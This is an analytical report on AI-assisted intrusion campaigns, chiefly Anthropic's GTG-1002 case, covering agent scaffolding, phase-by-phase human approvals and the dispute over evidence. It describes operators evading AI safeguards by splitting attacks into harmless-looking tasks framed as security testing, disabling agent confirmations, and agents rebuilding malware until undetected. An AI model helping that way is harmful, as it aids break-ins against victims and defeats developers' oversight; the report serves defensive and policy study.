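# AI-assisted cyber intrusion campaigns: their stages and the points where people decide

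## Intrusion campaigns, AI agents and who reports on them

An intrusion campaign is a planned series of steps by which someone breaks into the computer systems of one or more organisations to steal, spy, extort or disrupt. The person or group behind it is the threat actor, and an operator is anyone on that side who directs, approves, checks or carries out the steps. Since 2025, AI companies and security firms have published several cases in which operators gave some or most of this work to AI models but kept certain decisions for themselves. Nearly everything the public knows about these cases comes from companies that sell the AI or protection against it.

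### The stages of an intrusion

Marlow Shipping is an invented freight company with four hundred staff and offices in two ports. A threat actor targets it, perhaps for its customs records, or perhaps only because it appeared on a list of firms with out-of-date software. The next stage is reconnaissance, which means finding out which of Marlow's systems face the internet, who works there and which suppliers it trusts. The operators get their first access when an accounts clerk types her password into a fake sign-in page, which lets one of them log in as her.

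The clerk's account gives the operator limited access, so she searches the places she can reach for more credentials, meaning passwords, keys and the digital tokens that stand in for them. One of these belongs to a technician with administrator's rights. Privilege escalation is this move from an account that can do little to one that can do nearly anything. Lateral movement is going from one compromised system to others in the same network, here from the clerk's laptop to the file server and on to the bookings database. The operator gathers the valuable records in one place (collection) and copies them out of Marlow's systems (exfiltration). At some point she also sets up a spare account, so that resetting the clerk's password won't lock her out.

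Real intrusions are seldom this linear. Each new machine may hold credentials for others, so the middle stages repeat, and security teams often divide them more finely using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. The whole sequence can also be fast. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who took less than an hour to get into an internet-facing programming notebook, take cloud credentials from it, use those to fetch the key to a second server, and copy out an internal database from there.

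AI has changed who does the work in these stages more than it has changed the stages themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers it describes mostly got in through stolen credentials, phishing, exposed services and unpatched devices. Some groups did use Claude to find previously unreported software flaws, but the kinds of attack were familiar.

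### Agents and what surrounds them

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can describe a step of an intrusion but cannot carry it out. An agent is a model run in a loop inside a program that gives it tools. A tool is anything the program will do at the model's request, such as searching a folder, opening a web page or running a command. The model reads the task and requests a tool call. The program makes the call and returns the result as text, and the model then either requests another call or stops. Anthropic describes its own agents as repeating this cycle until the task is complete. An agent's next step depends on the result of the last one, whereas an ordinary script's steps are fixed before it starts.

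A coding agent is an agent made for software work that can run commands and edit files. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code gathers context, acts and then verifies the results, and can help with anything a person can do from the command line. Coding agents keep appearing in accounts of break-ins because much of the work of intrusion, like that of system administration, is done at the command line.

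The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A tool wrapped to fit the standard can be used by any agent that supports it, without a new connection being written each time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the operators of GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign, used MCP to connect Claude Code to open-source penetration-testing tools. (GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for groups it has caught misusing AI. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weak points.) According to the paper, this turned Claude Code from a code-writing assistant into an attack platform.

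Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. This limits long jobs, because the window has to hold the results of past tool calls as well as the instructions. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about the company's coding agent, notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. A campaign that lasts days therefore needs notes stored outside the model, in files that a fresh session can read. Anthropic found that GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, kept its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions in such files so that operators could resume mid-campaign.

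Scaffolding is the code, tools and stored notes around a model that let it carry out long tasks. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of the field, that the model is the core of an agent but not the whole of it, and in campaigns the rest can matter a great deal. One piece of scaffolding is the orchestrator, which splits a large job into smaller ones, assigns them to sub-agents and tracks progress. Each sub-agent has its own loop and a narrow task, and many can run at once. GTG-10007 had a lead agent that divided reconnaissance and the work inside breached networks among sub-agents running in parallel.

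An orchestrator can be a model, ordinary code, or a mixture of the two. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a mixture, in which Claude broke the attack into tasks while the surrounding framework kept track of the operation's state and moved it from phase to phase. Threat actors can also download a framework instead of building one. Anthropic says that PentAGI, a publicly available framework, reproduces much of the same scaffolding, and that several of the operations the company disrupted ran on public frameworks or derivatives of them.

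### Advice, execution and orchestration

"The hackers used AI" can describe very different arrangements. The simplest is advice, where a person asks and the model answers or drafts. Anthropic describes cases of people who used Claude conversationally, as an engineering assistant, to help write phishing kits and malware. In this arrangement, the model's output has no effect until a person uses it.

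Execution means the AI carries out a step itself. GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, had Claude run commands on victims' systems, harvest credentials and move through networks. A person made each decision about whom to target.

In orchestration, the AI system runs many steps and sets the order of at least some of them. For example, an operator in GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, kept a file that defined the scope for each target. A workflow used that file to assign reconnaissance and break-in work to agents running in parallel, retested their findings, merged the ones that worked into a report and moved on to the next target.

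These labels fit parts of a campaign better than whole campaigns. GTG-20006, the example of execution, also had agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, and scheduled jobs that harvested victims' cloud storage without human involvement. The product someone uses does not determine which label applies either. Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. About 80 per cent of the account holders had misused Claude Code, which can execute steps, yet the most common use was preparation. Sixty-nine per cent used AI to develop malware or other attack tools, while only 54 account holders, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts because there was enough detail to classify them, so the percentages describe that selection and not AI misuse in general.

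*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the documented misuse of AI before 2025 as mostly assistive. Attackers used it to write better phishing lures, develop malware faster, translate text and research targets. Other misuse may have gone undocumented, because a phishing email looks much the same to its recipient whether or not a model drafted it. How much AI use comes to light therefore depends on who is in a position to see it.

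### Where the public evidence comes from

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on threat intelligence, lists six kinds of evidence about AI and hacking. Most concern what models can do in tests or what criminals say on forums. Evidence of what happened in a particular break-in comes from AI developers' logs and from forensic work done after the attack. The essay classes the occasional discovery of an attacker's own server as forensics, but such a server yields a very different record from a victim's logs.

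AI developers have the most detailed view of these campaigns because they can see the prompts and tool calls on their own services, often for the length of a campaign. Anthropic, for example, can describe what an operator asked for and what Claude then did. Developers cannot see much else, and Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 report that its visibility is limited to the use of Claude. If a group splits its work between two companies' models, each company sees only part of it, and if the group runs a downloadable model on its own machines, no developer sees that work. Logs can also contain boasts. When the operators who broke into an energy company said they could remotely control the car chargers in customers' homes, Anthropic reported it as their claim.

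Even the account holder's identity can mislead, because attackers steal API keys, the strings of characters that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The developer's records then show the attacker's traffic under a legitimate customer's name. One thief used a key stolen in an intrusion to attack other organisations for about three weeks, and a lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

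Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. It has commercial reasons both to play down and to publicise such cases, since a crime committed with Claude is bad publicity but also advertises Claude's abilities. Anthropic ends its 2025 account by arguing that the abilities the attackers exploited make Claude crucial for defence. In the 2026 account, it stresses that it found no malicious cyber activity on its most advanced models, which have extra safeguards. This may well be true, but outsiders do not have the logs to check it.

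Incident responders have records from the victim's systems, such as sign-ins, commands and network traffic, but not the prompts, so they must infer the AI's part from the intruder's behavior. Speed is weak evidence, because ordinary scripts are fast too. Clark, who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, asks instead whether someone wrote the commands beforehand or an agent composed them during the session. Several things in the notebook intrusion point to an agent. The intruder asked for a database table although nothing on the machine had indicated that it existed, and a stray planning remark in Chinese appeared among commands that were otherwise in English. Values from one result appeared in the next command. The commands also trimmed and divided their output in ways that suit a program more than a human reader.

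Clark concedes that a well-made human script could show any one of those formatting habits, but relies on all of them appearing together in a 113-second session. The argument is persuasive for that last phase of the intrusion, but it cannot establish which model the intruder used, what instructions the model had, or whether a person approved any of the steps. Security Magazine overstated the claim by reporting that AI had driven the entire attack, when Clark had said this only of the part after the first access.

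The evidence of AI use is weaker in an earlier Sysdig case. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) infer it from the intruder's speed, tidy and well-commented code, and references to things that were made up or outside the victim's organisation. These references include a code repository that does not exist and two account numbers that count up and down through the digits. They say these signs "suggest" a model, which is about right. A person copying a sample from a manual could leave such a number behind, and an intruder who knows what responders look for could plant or remove such signs.

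Most of this material never becomes public. Only the victim, and perhaps a firm it hires, holds the records, and *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that 15 per cent of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. The responders who do publish usually have a product or service to sell. Sysdig, for example, makes software that detects intrusions in cloud systems, and Brucato and Clark list the company's detection rules along with their findings.

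Attackers occasionally leave their own machines exposed. In 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the workspace of a Chinese-speaking threat actor because the actor's AI agent had started a file server in the wrong folder. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* quotes Andy Piazza, a senior director at Unit 42, on reading the configuration files and the instructions the attackers had given their models. Such a find can show the AI's work together with the operator's manual work, a combination that AI developers and incident responders don't normally see.

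This evidence still has gaps. Unit 42 recovered no operator input after the opening task in the agent session it reconstructed, which could mean that the operator gave none or that the record of it is lost. Which of these happened matters for any claim that the agent worked alone. The actor had also deleted a file that listed further targets, so the victims Unit 42 confirmed may not be all of them. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on prompt logs left on attackers' computers. One log shows a model drafting a series of campaign emails but doesn't show whether anyone sent them. Finds of this sort probably over-represent careless attackers. Unit 42 also has the same sales interest as the responders, and it recommends Palo Alto Networks' firewalls and AI security services on the same page as the evidence.

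Sometimes two of these views cover the same campaign. The exposed server showed signs that the threat actor had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the chats were missing. OpenAI had its own records. It told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

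## The 2025 espionage campaign, stage by stage

In September 2025 the espionage group GTG-1002 used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, by Anthropic's count, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It published a report on the campaign on 13 November.

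Retellings sometimes merge those two numbers. Most of the attempts failed, but CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise one of the more careful accounts, opens by reporting that at least 30 organisations were breached.

Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that misuse of Claude had been changing all year. In March 2025, people were copying and pasting from chatbot sessions to build malware and phishing lures. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster. Klein called the September operation "the most autonomous misuse we've seen". Anthropic contrasts it with a June case in which an intruder started from already-compromised remote-access connections and people directed the work throughout.

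### Detection and attribution

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) is the transcript of a 17 December 2025 hearing where Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave more detail under oath. An automated system flagged the activity within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive step, and people then investigated. When a congressman asked why it had taken that long, Graham said the group had hidden the origin of its traffic behind a private network of relays and had broken the attack into small parts that looked harmless one at a time.

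Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Graham gave three grounds: technical evidence from the relay network, targets that matched those of earlier Chinese operations, and the operators' habits. They kept to the Chinese working day, stopped for lunch and took Chinese national holidays off. Klein similarly told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, never at weekends, and that its infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of known Chinese state actors. He added that he could not disclose everything that pointed to China.

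Working hours are the weakest of these grounds. China shares its time zone with Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia, and a careful group could deliberately work misleading hours. The holidays narrow the possibilities a little. The infrastructure evidence would probably persuade other analysts most, but Anthropic has described it only in general terms.

The hours of activity are more useful as evidence of how the campaign ran. Software can run without breaks, so if activity dropped at midday and stopped at weekends, people were probably starting the runs and checking the results, even when a single run went on for hours without them.

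### How the framework divided the work

The operators' hardest work was building the framework that would run Claude, before Claude attacked anyone. Klein described this to CyberScoop as the "human intensive" part of the operation. After that, an operator entered a target and clicked a button. The AI Incident Database reproduces part of the Wall Street Journal's first report, and that part quotes Klein on the click of a button but not on the work of building the framework.

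Suppose the target had been Marlow Shipping, the invented freight company. One Claude session might list which of Marlow's systems can be reached from the internet. Another would look for likely weak points in those systems, and a later one would check whether a particular password works on a particular server. A security tester working for Marlow could ask for any of these things. The framework kept the record of how the tasks fit together into an attack, and gave each session only the part it needed.

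Anthropic reports that GTG-1002's framework worked in this way, and that the operators passed the work off as legitimate security testing. The sub-agents had tasks such as scanning, testing credentials or extracting data. The framework collected the results of many sessions, so an operation could stop and resume days later without an operator having to reconstruct what had happened. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group also spread the tasks across many accounts, with separate instances of Claude working on different targets.

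The group used mostly ordinary tools. Anthropic lists network scanners, password crackers, database exploitation frameworks and programs for analysing software, nearly all open source. The group's own code connected these tools through MCP, so Claude could run commands on a separate machine, operate a web browser, analyse code and confirm whether an attack had worked. Graham accepted in his written testimony that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques.

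Anthropic concludes from this reliance on common tools that less experienced and less wealthy groups could now mount large attacks. Klein's remark about the framework suggests otherwise, since free scanners don't much help a group that cannot build one. Both can be true, but Anthropic's conclusion depends on someone sharing a working framework. Public frameworks such as PentAGI have since made one easier to get.

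### The six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. It published times only for two worked examples, which appear here beside the phases they illustrate.

| Phase | What the AI did | What people did | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets and starting | Very little until it had a target | Chose the target, entered it and started the framework | None given |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped systems, sign-in methods and possible weak points at several targets at once | Set the direction and reviewed the findings | None given |
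| 3. Finding and testing weaknesses | Researched weak points, wrote and tested attack code, and reported the results | Reviewed the report and approved exploitation | Example: AI 1–4 hours, people 2–10 minutes |
| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials, worked out what each one opened and moved between systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems | None given |
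| 5. Data collection | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Reviewed a summary and approved the final exfiltration targets | Example: AI 2–6 hours, people 5–20 minutes |
| 6. Documentation and handover | Kept files on systems, credentials, stolen data and progress | Used the files to resume work, plan and hand over to colleagues | None given |

The numbered phases overlap. Anthropic's description of reconnaissance includes a case in which Claude mapped a victim's internal network and identified its databases, which it could hardly have done from outside. The documentation in phase 6 continued throughout the campaign, partly so that a second operator could take over a job from the files. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its continuing access to other teams after collecting what it wanted from the first intrusions. No public source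 describes what those teams did with the access or whether they used AI.

The first worked example, listed under phase 3, also covers more than that phase. Claude scans a target, finds a weakness, researches it, writes and tests code to exploit it, uses the code to break in, and then lists internal services and administrators' pages. This took one to four hours of Claude's work and two to ten minutes of a person's.

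In the second example, Claude signs in to a database with stolen credentials and works out how it is organised. It extracts account details and password hashes, scrambled forms of passwords that an attacker can try to crack. It then identifies the most powerful accounts and creates a hidden account so the group can return. Finally, it downloads the results, sorts them by sensitivity and usefulness, and writes a summary. This takes Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

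If the shortest human times go with the shortest AI times, and the longest with the longest, people account for 3 to 5 per cent of the working time in both examples. That is well below the 10 to 20 per cent of effort that Anthropic attributes to people across the campaign, so the figures must measure different things. The examples leave out building the framework and choosing targets, for instance.

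Anthropic does not explain how it timed the operators. It could see when Claude delivered a report and when the next instruction arrived, but not what a person did in between. The ranges may cover one operation or several. Paul, Weiss, a law firm that summarised the report for its clients, treats twenty minutes as the most that people spent on any key phase. Anthropic gives that figure for one database operation and does not give a maximum for the campaign.

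### Where the operators gave approval

Anthropic names three authorisation points. An operator approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and made the final decision on what data to take and keep. Klein told CyberScoop that at the first point, Claude returned a list of what it had found at a target and went no further until a person had reviewed it.

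The approval to exploit came later than its name suggests. The operator was approving entry to a target that had already been under attack for some time. Anthropic's first example lists Claude's five tasks beside the operator's actions, and it places the operator's review and approval between the third task, developing the exploit, and the fourth, using it to get in. Paul, Weiss also places the approval just before the fourth task. By then Claude had tested its code, apparently against the target's own systems, and confirmed from the responses that it worked.

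Anthropic gives two slightly different accounts of how operators authorised the use of stolen credentials. In its overview, operators authorised their use for lateral movement. In its account of phase 4, Claude tested credentials on one system after another by itself, and people stepped in only to review what it had collected and to authorise access to particularly sensitive systems. Because testing stolen credentials means using them, the second account implies that much of the movement through a victim's network went ahead under a general permission, with individual approval only for the most sensitive systems.

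In the database example, the operator approves the final exfiltration targets after Claude has downloaded the results to what Anthropic calls a "local system", sorted them and written a summary. If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had left the victim's network before anyone approved its removal. If it was inside the victim's network, the operator still decided whether the data got out.

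*Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the case's entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue, supports the second reading because it classes the stored files as data gathered before exfiltration. Anthropic's overview fits the first reading a little better. It describes operators deciding on retention as well as scope, and people can only decide whether to retain something they already have. The published evidence does not settle which reading is correct. On either reading, the operator's decision came after Claude had extracted the records, and the published evidence shows no separate approval for the hidden account.

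The number of human decisions also depends on what counts as one. In its summary post, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The three in the full report are examples, and choosing the target would be a fourth. CyberScoop counted at least four places in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work.

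"Per hacking campaign" probably means per target, because in the full report operators begin "campaigns" by entering a target. Thirty targets would then require 120 to 180 decisions if every attack ran to the end. Most didn't, so the real total was lower. Even so, at a few minutes each, the decisions would have been steady work for somebody, which fits the office hours.

Anthropic corrected the summary post the day after publishing it. The post originally stated that Claude made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic changed to thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second". The full report already had the lower rate, but the summary, which most people were likely to read instead, had exaggerated the speed by a factor of hundreds or more.

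### The dispute over the evidence

Outside experts objected within days, most commonly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are the traces an intruder leaves, such as internet addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of files. Security firms publish them so that others can search their own networks for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher whom CyberScoop quotes, said the report contained nothing defenders could act on and pointed out that detections already existed for the off-the-shelf techniques it described. The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to an article excerpted in the AI Incident Database.

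The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collects several of the harsher reactions. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn complained that Anthropic had not identified the tools, the stolen information or any way for a response team to recognise an AI agent in its network. The Stack compares the report unfavourably with the security firm Volexity's October 2025 report on another group with suspected links to China. Volexity also concluded that the group it studied was using language models, and it published indicators.

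The comparison is fair about the indicators, but they would prove less than the critics imply. They could show that somebody had broken into a network, and perhaps tie several break-ins to one group, but not that Claude had chosen the next step or written the attack code. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from senseless decisions, the pace of the campaign and the variety of its activity, and it acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove it. Anthropic had the prompts and tool calls but published no extracts.

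Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. But CyberScoop reports that she also wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done as well, how often people had to intervene, and how reliable the output was. Anthropic based its claim of autonomy mainly on the pace and volume of requests and on the amount of data going into Claude, which far exceeded the text coming out. That is consistent with a model sifting stolen records, but it does not show how much of the work needed a model, since scripts are also fast.

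Others suspected Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favoured them, were manipulating him. LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open models out of existence. Meta had released open models, so LeCun had an interest in the argument too.

Anthropic did use the case politically. In his testimony, Graham described the campaign and then asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and permanent government testing of AI models. This is a reason to want the underlying evidence, but it is weak evidence that the story is false. A company inventing an example would have had little reason to say that the attackers used its own product, or to tell Congress that they had gone undetected for up to two weeks.

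Another doubt concerned the choice of model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model and avoided an American company's monitoring. She suspected that the attackers wanted Washington to notice them. But they hid behind private relays and a network of accounts, which a group that wanted attention would hardly have needed. Graham gave a simpler explanation, that American models were the best available. He credited this to US limits on chip exports, a policy Anthropic wanted Congress to keep, but his explanation does not depend on whether he was right about the limits.

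Some outside readers were less dismissive. In *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, Uren (2025) accepted the account and saw a gain in speed and scale for attackers who care more about reaching many targets than about staying hidden. A researcher at the security company Huntress said more modestly in The Stack that it was interesting to see attackers use MCP to automate the dull parts of the job.

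Some of the dispute was about wording. Anthropic's summary post called the campaign a large-scale attack carried out "without substantial human intervention", while Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Republicans on the House Committee on Homeland Security used "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the title of their hearing announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). That description fits the published phases better than Anthropic's does.

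### What later disclosures added

Anthropic has answered some of these objections. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham repeated this under oath and said the recipients included other leading AI developers. The recipients may have been able to check parts of the story, but none of the accounts here includes their findings.

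Graham's testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security also partly answered Easterly's question about people. He said the human operators' work was to review Claude's output and direct the models. His preliminary estimate was that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team, and Klein had given CyberScoop a similar number. Neither explained how Anthropic arrived at its estimate, and the company has not released a breakdown of which tasks would have gone more slowly with ordinary automation. Graham also said that Claude frequently made things up, including credentials, but he did not give a rate.

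The hearing produced little other new evidence. Members asked more about chip exports, electricity and skilled workers than about the intrusions, and nobody asked Graham to name a victim or hand over technical records. His written statement lists foreign governments and global companies as the targets, though some members described the campaign as an attack on the United States. American companies may have been among the targets, but Graham did not identify any.

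In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that GTG-1002 had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic's original report had confirmed access to technology companies and government agencies but had not mentioned critical infrastructure as a category. Guru and colleagues don't name any victims either, so their paper adds to Anthropic's account without giving outsiders a new way to check it.

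The same caution applies to the campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK. Almost every line cites Anthropic's report, so the entry provides little independent confirmation. It also calls the group's connection to China "likely", whereas Anthropic expressed high confidence. Its introduction describes the operations, including exfiltration, as taking place at approximately 30 organisations, but that was the number of targets.

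Anthropic's reporting has since become more useful to defenders. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company's September 2026 threat report includes indicators of compromise and detailed accounts of several campaigns. But that report covers activity from December 2025 onwards, so its indicators do not help an organisation find out whether GTG-1002 was in its network three months earlier.

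## The roles people play in an AI-run intrusion

GTG-1002's operators built the framework, picked the targets, approved steps and read the results. Accounts of AI-run break-ins tend to call all of this "human in the loop", which gives readers little idea of what people did. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents in general, notes that a person may set a goal, approve a plan, intervene halfway or inspect the finished work, and that each position gives a different view of what the agent is doing. For intrusion campaigns, it helps to separate six roles.

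### Six roles

Suppose again that agents are breaking into Marlow Shipping. Somebody first sets the target and the aim, deciding that Marlow is worth attacking and that the agents should get its customs records. Authorising a step means giving permission for work that would otherwise wait, as when an agent reports a way into the bookings database and an operator tells it to go in. Validating a result means checking whether what an agent reported is true, for example by trying a password it listed as working.

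Taking over means doing a step by hand because the agent failed at it or was never assigned it. If the agent can't get into Marlow's backup server, an operator may log in herself. Maintaining the workflow means building and changing the instructions, tools and stored notes that the agents use. Using the product means benefiting from what the campaign has taken. A spy reads the customs records, a thief sells them, and an extortionist threatens to publish them.

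Some of these roles are easy to confuse. Setting an aim starts the work, while authorising a step lets paused work continue. An operator who logs in to the backup server herself has taken over from the agent, but if she rewrites the agent's instructions so that it can get in next time, she is maintaining the workflow. Watching an agent is not a separate role, because it changes nothing until the operator approves, checks, corrects or steps in.

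One person can fill all six roles, or a large group can divide them. A machine can also do some of the work, such as testing a password or suggesting how much ransom to ask for.

### Permission and truth

Authorising a step means permitting it, while validating a report means establishing whether it is true, and an operator can do either without the other. Suppose an agent reports that it has a working password for Marlow's payroll server. An operator who replies "go ahead" has authorised the next step, but she still doesn't know whether the password works, or whether the server belongs to Marlow or to a contractor. Another operator validates the report by trying the password and finding that it works, but refuses to authorise the next step because the payroll staff might notice.

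An operator can review an AI's findings without validating them. In Anthropic's worked example of a GTG-1002 break-in, the operator reviews Claude's findings and recommendations and then approves exploitation. If the operator only read Claude's report, the review established only what Claude had reported. Validation requires other evidence, such as a second test or a look at the system itself. Anthropic states that Claude's unreliable results required careful validation, but it does not describe how GTG-1002's operators did this.

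Machines can do much of the validating, because a test can show whether a password works. GTG-50020's workflow, for example, retested its agents' findings before adding them to a report. Whether to use the password depends on what the group wants and what it is willing to risk. The operator still makes that decision when they set a rule beforehand, such as allowing the use of any credential found inside Marlow's network.

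### Four cases compared

Published accounts rarely separate these roles. In the table, "documented" means the company that holds the evidence describes a person or group filling the role. "Inferred" means something else in the account suggests that someone filled the role, but another reading is possible.

| Role | GTG-2002 | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 | Unit 42's extortion case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
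| Setting targets and aims | Documented, though scan results helped to pick victims | Documented | Inferred from how the searches began | Documented |
| Authorising a step | Inferred from the requests | Inferred | Not described | Documented only in general terms |
| Validating a result | Not described | Machine tests of malware; no person described | Documented for new software flaws | Inferred |
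| Taking over by hand | Inferred | Not described | Inferred from "hands-on" work | Inferred |
| Maintaining the workflow | Documented | Documented | Documented | Inferred |
| Using the product | Documented: extortion | Documented: espionage and choosing new targets | Documented: operators read the output | Documented: extortion |

The GTG-2002 campaign comes closest to one person working with an assistant. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude a file of preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Claude scanned for exposed systems, harvested credentials, extracted data and read the victims' financial records to work out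 how much to demand. The demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

Anthropic has given different impressions of how much the criminal decided. Its August 2025 report calls the file "simply a preferential guide" and credits Claude with both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. In November, when Anthropic compared the case with GTG-1002, it described people as "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be true if the criminal kept giving Claude jobs and Claude chose how to do them. But each report also makes its own main case look new, in August by emphasising how much the AI had done and in November by emphasising how much people had still been doing in the earlier case.

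The August report includes sample session summaries, which Anthropic labels as simulated. In them the criminal supplies access to networks, asks for the valuable systems, has Claude repair broken tools, drops some targets and wants to move on to the next victim. In one, the criminal had also disabled confirmations, the prompts that require a user's approval before a coding agent acts. If the real sessions were like this, the criminal authorised work simply by requesting it, and Claude had no regular point at which to stop and wait for approval.

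The criminal's use of the stolen data is clearer. Claude drafted "profit plans" that listed ways to make money from a victim: extort the organisation, sell the data, or target individuals whose details were in it. A person still had to choose among these options and collect any payment. Anthropic does not report whether any victims paid.

GTG-20006's operators worked more on the system that ran the attacks. Its phishing workflows researched and registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for successful compromises. According to Anthropic, the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the skills behind these workflows. A skill is a stored set of instructions that Claude Code loads for a particular kind of task.

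Each time the same group's malware was detected, agents changed it repeatedly until no security product detected it, then placed the new version on servers for live use. Validation was therefore automated. The group seems to have approved deployment in advance when it designed this loop, since Anthropic mentions no pause for approval. Anthropic concludes that a capable group could now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders write them, but it doesn't report how long the rebuilding took.

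In GTG-20006's intrusions, people chose each target and directed Claude's movements, so their role went beyond maintenance. Anthropic's remark about refining skills comes from its description of the group's phishing. The group also used what it stole to find new targets. It broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, then combined guests' records with data from their devices to identify people connected with Ukraine.

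Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations in GTG-20006's planning, reconnaissance and live operations. That count may include organisations that somebody chose as targets but the group never broke into, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes them as "hit".

GTG-10007 targeted roughly fifty organisations and ran several lines of work at once. Some agents looked for unknown flaws in security products, others mapped foreign governments' networks, and thirteen more collected online material on a schedule. The collection and the research into flaws continued while the operators were away. According to Anthropic, people developed the workflows, read their output, and took part in intrusions once a workflow or a weak password had given the group access.

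The operator's closer involvement after access is documented, but it is an inference that the operator took over from Claude. Anthropic's heading for the third area, "hands-on intrusions", suggests a takeover, but the account under it describes Claude listing the machines on the network, harvesting credentials, copying material out and moving to the next system. The operator may have been steering Claude closely rather than doing by hand what Claude couldn't do.

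Anthropic reports that GTG-10007's workflows targeted organisations around the world, but that its people did hands-on work only against victims in China. It does not explain why. It also reports that the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. If both statements are right, agents probably got those records without close human involvement.

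It is less clear how much people were involved in choosing targets for GTG-10007 than for GTG-20006. Reconnaissance started from the sectors that interested the group, and each round's findings added targets for the next. The operators apparently chose the sectors and let the workflow add specific targets. To exploit software flaws, agents wrote attack code and tested it on lab copies of the product until it worked. Anthropic reports that the group validated several new flaws in the group's own lab, but doesn't say whether a person confirmed the automated test results.

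### The attacker in the ten-hour intrusion

The fourth case comes from an incident responder, so its evidence differs in kind from that of the earlier cases. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes agents that used more than 50 MITRE ATT&CK techniques in under ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that the same work would normally take human teams about two weeks. After the attacker got in through a public web service, agents mapped the internal network and searched the company's code for passwords and tokens. These gave access to the system that held the company's administrator credentials, and the attacker then took the keys to its cloud accounts.

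Unit 42 first called this a ransomware attack, then changed the wording to "ransom attack" the next day (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) compared the two versions in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* and found that they mention an extortion negotiation but not encryption. The attacker's use of the product remains partly unexplained, because Unit 42 reports the negotiation but doesn't say what the attacker threatened to do.

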